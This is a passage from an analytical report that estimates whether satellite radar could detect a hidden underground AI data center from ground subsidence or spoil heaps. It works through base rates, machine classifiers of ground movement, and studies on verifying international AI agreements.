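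The formula fails there because the width of a drainage dip depends on how far the fall in water pressure spreads through layers of sand or along faults. It can work where one small zone compresses, as it did at the laundry in Montemurlo, but it gives the depth of the ground that lost water. If a hall drained the rock above it, the estimate could be much shallower than the hall.

A long time series can help identify drainage. A dip caused by elastic closure of a finished cavity should stay the same width as it deepens, whereas the fall in water pressure caused by drainage spreads outwards. If a dip keeps widening after sinking at its centre has slowed, drainage is the more likely cause.

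### Searching a whole country

Suppose that a country has 5,000 patches of moving ground and one hidden hall, and that the hall has a 30 per cent chance of moving the surface enough to appear among them. Suppose also that analysts discard 99 per cent of the patches, because wells, slopes or known mines explain the movement or because its dates are wrong, but never discard the hall. These numbers are invented, although 5,000 lies between the two counts that Becattini and colleagues obtained for Italy.

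The rule leaves 50 sites to inspect. The chance that the hall is among them is still only 30 per cent, so each has, on average, a 0.6 per cent chance of being the hall. If the rule wrongly discarded the hall one time in five, the chance of finding it would fall to 24 per cent.

Better processing would not shorten the list much, because most of the 5,000 patches are real movement rather than false dips produced by noise. These can be ruled out only with information about what causes the movement.

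Discarding 99 per cent would also be hard. The classification of Italy left 21 per cent of the clusters, about 2,060, unexplained at the lower threshold. The same share of 5,000 patches would be 1,050. Some of the explanations are weak, because the procedure relies partly on whether a cluster overlaps a mapped landslide or a certain type of land use. An overlap does not prove that the mapped feature caused the movement.

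In practice, the searchers would not know whether a hall existed. If they thought the chance was 10 per cent beforehand, inspecting all 50 sites and finding nothing would lower it only to about 7 per cent, because a hall would probably not have been on the list.

### Checking one suspected site

A tip from an informant changes these odds. Suppose the tip gives the hillside and the time of the digging, and that tips of this quality are right one time in five. Suppose also that a real hall still has a 30 per cent chance of producing a visible dip, and that something else produces a dip of the right size, in the right place and at the right time, in 1 per cent of cases. That 1 per cent is a little under half the share of Italy that moves by at least 5 millimetres a year, a share that isn't filtered by date.

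| Out of 1,000 such tips | Matching dip | No dip |
|---|---|---|
| Hall present | 60 | 140 |
| No hall | 8 | 792 |
| Share with a hall | 88% | 15% |

A matching dip raises the chance of a hall from 20 to 88 per cent. Finding no dip lowers it only to 15 per cent, so radar could support the tip much more strongly than refute it.

The result depends heavily on how often other causes produce a matching dip nearby. If the hillside were in a mining district where 10 per cent of places had such a dip, there would be 80 false matches instead of 8, and a match would raise the chance of a hall only to 43 per cent.

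### Sorting moving ground by machine

Programs can already classify ground movement by type across a continent. In *Wide-Area Supervised Classification of Ground Deformation Phenomena*, Palamà, Barra and colleagues (2025) used the full-resolution maps of the European Ground Motion Service. Because the noise in the rates is about 2 millimetres a year, they grouped only points that moved faster than 5 millimetres a year. They then used existing records from Italy and Poland to label thousands of these groups as landslides, deep slope movements (the slow creep of a whole mountainside) or subsidence.

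The researchers then trained a classifier made of many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the trees before it. It uses 21 measures of each area, including speed, acceleration, seasonal movement, height, slope and land cover.

| Recorded cause | Areas tested | Areas correctly identified (recall) | Labels that were correct (precision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landslide | 2,613 | 95% | 91% |
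| Deep slope movement | 660 | 64% | 83% |
| Subsidence | 4,245 | 99% | 99% |

Overall, the program misclassified 386 of 7,518 areas, or about 5 per cent. Most of these errors were deep slope movements that it labelled as landslides. The true error rate may be higher, because some of the test areas may also have been in the training data. Palamà and colleagues describe a test on a tenth of their 15,898 labelled areas, or about 1,590, but their error table contains almost five times as many.

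Height and slope influenced the classifier more than any other measure. The subsidence examples came largely from the region around the Po plain and from Polish mining districts, while the landslides were on hills and mountains, so the classifier partly learned to tell flat land from steep. It might do worse on subsidence in the mountains, the kind a hall in strong rock would probably cause.

Palamà and colleagues then classified about 485,000 areas across Europe. The program must give every area one of three labels. None of the labels is for tunnels or other excavations, so the program cannot pick out a hall, although it could help an analyst set aside likely landslides.

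Finding a dip is a separate task from identifying its cause. *Deep Learning Framework for Detecting Ground Deformation in the Built Environment*, the study that searched a map of the United Kingdom, gives error rates for detection in simulated data. The program found 97.9 per cent of the simulated dips and raised a false alarm on 2.1 per cent of the maps without one. It examines squares about 2.2 kilometres wide, and roughly 49,000 of these would cover the United Kingdom. At the same error rate, about 1,000 squares would produce false alarms.

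The program had more difficulty with the real map, where it marked slate quarries, landslides, ground that rose as groundwater recovered from pumping, and a rocky Scottish shore that only appeared to rise because of processing errors. The researchers had trained it partly on simulated mines 3 to 80 metres deep. An opening at a depth of 200 metres would cause a wider, gentler dip than those mines.

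### The heap of excavated rock

Digging also changes the surface where crews dump the rock. If loose, broken rock takes up 50 per cent more room, the 500,000 cubic metres from the example hall would make a heap of 750,000 cubic metres. At an average thickness of 10 metres, the heap would cover 75,000 square metres, three quarters of the area of the hall's site.

Radar can detect the dumping as a loss of coherence. If the work took three years, the crew would add about 8,200 cubic metres of rock in the 12 days between Sentinel-1 passes, enough to cover about 80 full-resolution pixels to a depth of 1 metre. The fresh rock replaces the surfaces that reflected the radar on the previous pass, so coherence there falls close to zero.

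In a desert, the active part of the spoil heap would lose coherence and stand out clearly against the coherent ground around it. One pair of images can show this loss, without the need to detect millimetres of movement. In woods or cropland, coherence is often low anyway, so a new patch would be much less noticeable. A single loss could also come from a flood or a ploughed field. Repeated losses in the same place over three years suggest earthworks, but a quarry, a landfill site or a large building project would look similar.

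Once the crew stops adding rock to part of the heap, that part can become coherent again, and analysts can measure how it settles. The pieces shift closer together and their sharp edges break. Settling is fastest at first and can continue for years. If the heap loses an assumed 1 per cent of its thickness, its surface sinks by 100 millimetres, about 50 times the dip over the example hall in strong, dry rock. Settling dumps are common enough that Becattini and colleagues give them their own category.

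The heap also presses on the ground beneath it with the same 13 billion newtons of weight that the builders removed from the hall. Spread over 75,000 square metres of the strong rock assumed for the hall, this weight would lower the surface by about 1.7 millimetres, and soft soil would sink much further. An analyst could therefore mistake movement caused by the heap for a dip over the hall.

The spoil heap's volume is more informative than its settlement because, unlike a dip in the ground, it gives a fairly direct measure of how much rock the crew removed. The best way to measure it is to compare elevation models from before and after the digging. Sentinel-1 interferograms are poorly suited to this because the height of a heap barely affects them.

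Analysts cannot tell what an excavation is for from its volume alone. A road tunnel 7 kilometres long, with an assumed cross-section of 70 square metres, produces almost as much rock as the example hall. At Punggye-ri, analysts could interpret the growing heap of rock because they already knew what the tunnels were for.

### What writers on AI agreements expect

Research on AI agreements discusses the detection of underground construction briefly. Scher and Thiergart list geophysical methods among the tools of national intelligence agencies, alongside satellite photographs, infrared images, analysis of power grids and human sources. They say that agencies already use geophysical methods to detect underground construction, but warn that these may not be enough on their own to distinguish a data center from other digging. The Italian surveys suggest that even distinguishing digging from other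 causes of ground movement is difficult.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that satellite or aerial images could help find hidden data centers, especially when combined with inspections of suspect sites, but that hidden sites with strong operational security would be difficult to find.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals and found that only Scher and Thiergart's list included geophysical detection. Koopmanschap and Barten use the term for sensors that pick up vibrations, sound or electromagnetic emissions. They call it "a confirmation tool, not a search tool" because someone has to place the sensors near a suspected facility. They consider it especially helpful underground, where cameras are useless, but do not estimate the smallest facility it could detect.

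That reason does not apply to satellite radar, which needs no equipment near the site and covers whole countries. The base-rate example still supports the same advice, because a national radar search would produce a long list of places and would probably miss the hall.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect ordinary satellite images to reveal most unconcealed data centers of 10 megawatts or more, mainly because of the cooling equipment outside. Ten megawatts is enough to power about 10,000 H100 chips. If the owner hides the site, they cannot rule out facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 such chips. The example hall, with 100,000, is at the top of that range. They also estimate that about a million AI chips may remain unaccounted for after analysts trace the known owners, enough for about ten such halls if all of them were in such halls.

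Teague and colleagues think underground sites are a likelier way to evade an agreement than underwater ones, but that disguising data centers as ordinary industrial buildings would be easier still. A search for moving ground would not find those buildings. For underwater sites, they calculate how much the sea would warm and how far the noise would carry. They discuss satellite radar as a way to track cable-laying ships and shipyards, not to measure ground movement.

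Koopmanschap and Barten do not calculate how far the ground above a buried hall would move, and neither do Teague and colleagues. The two earlier papers do not appear to include this calculation either.
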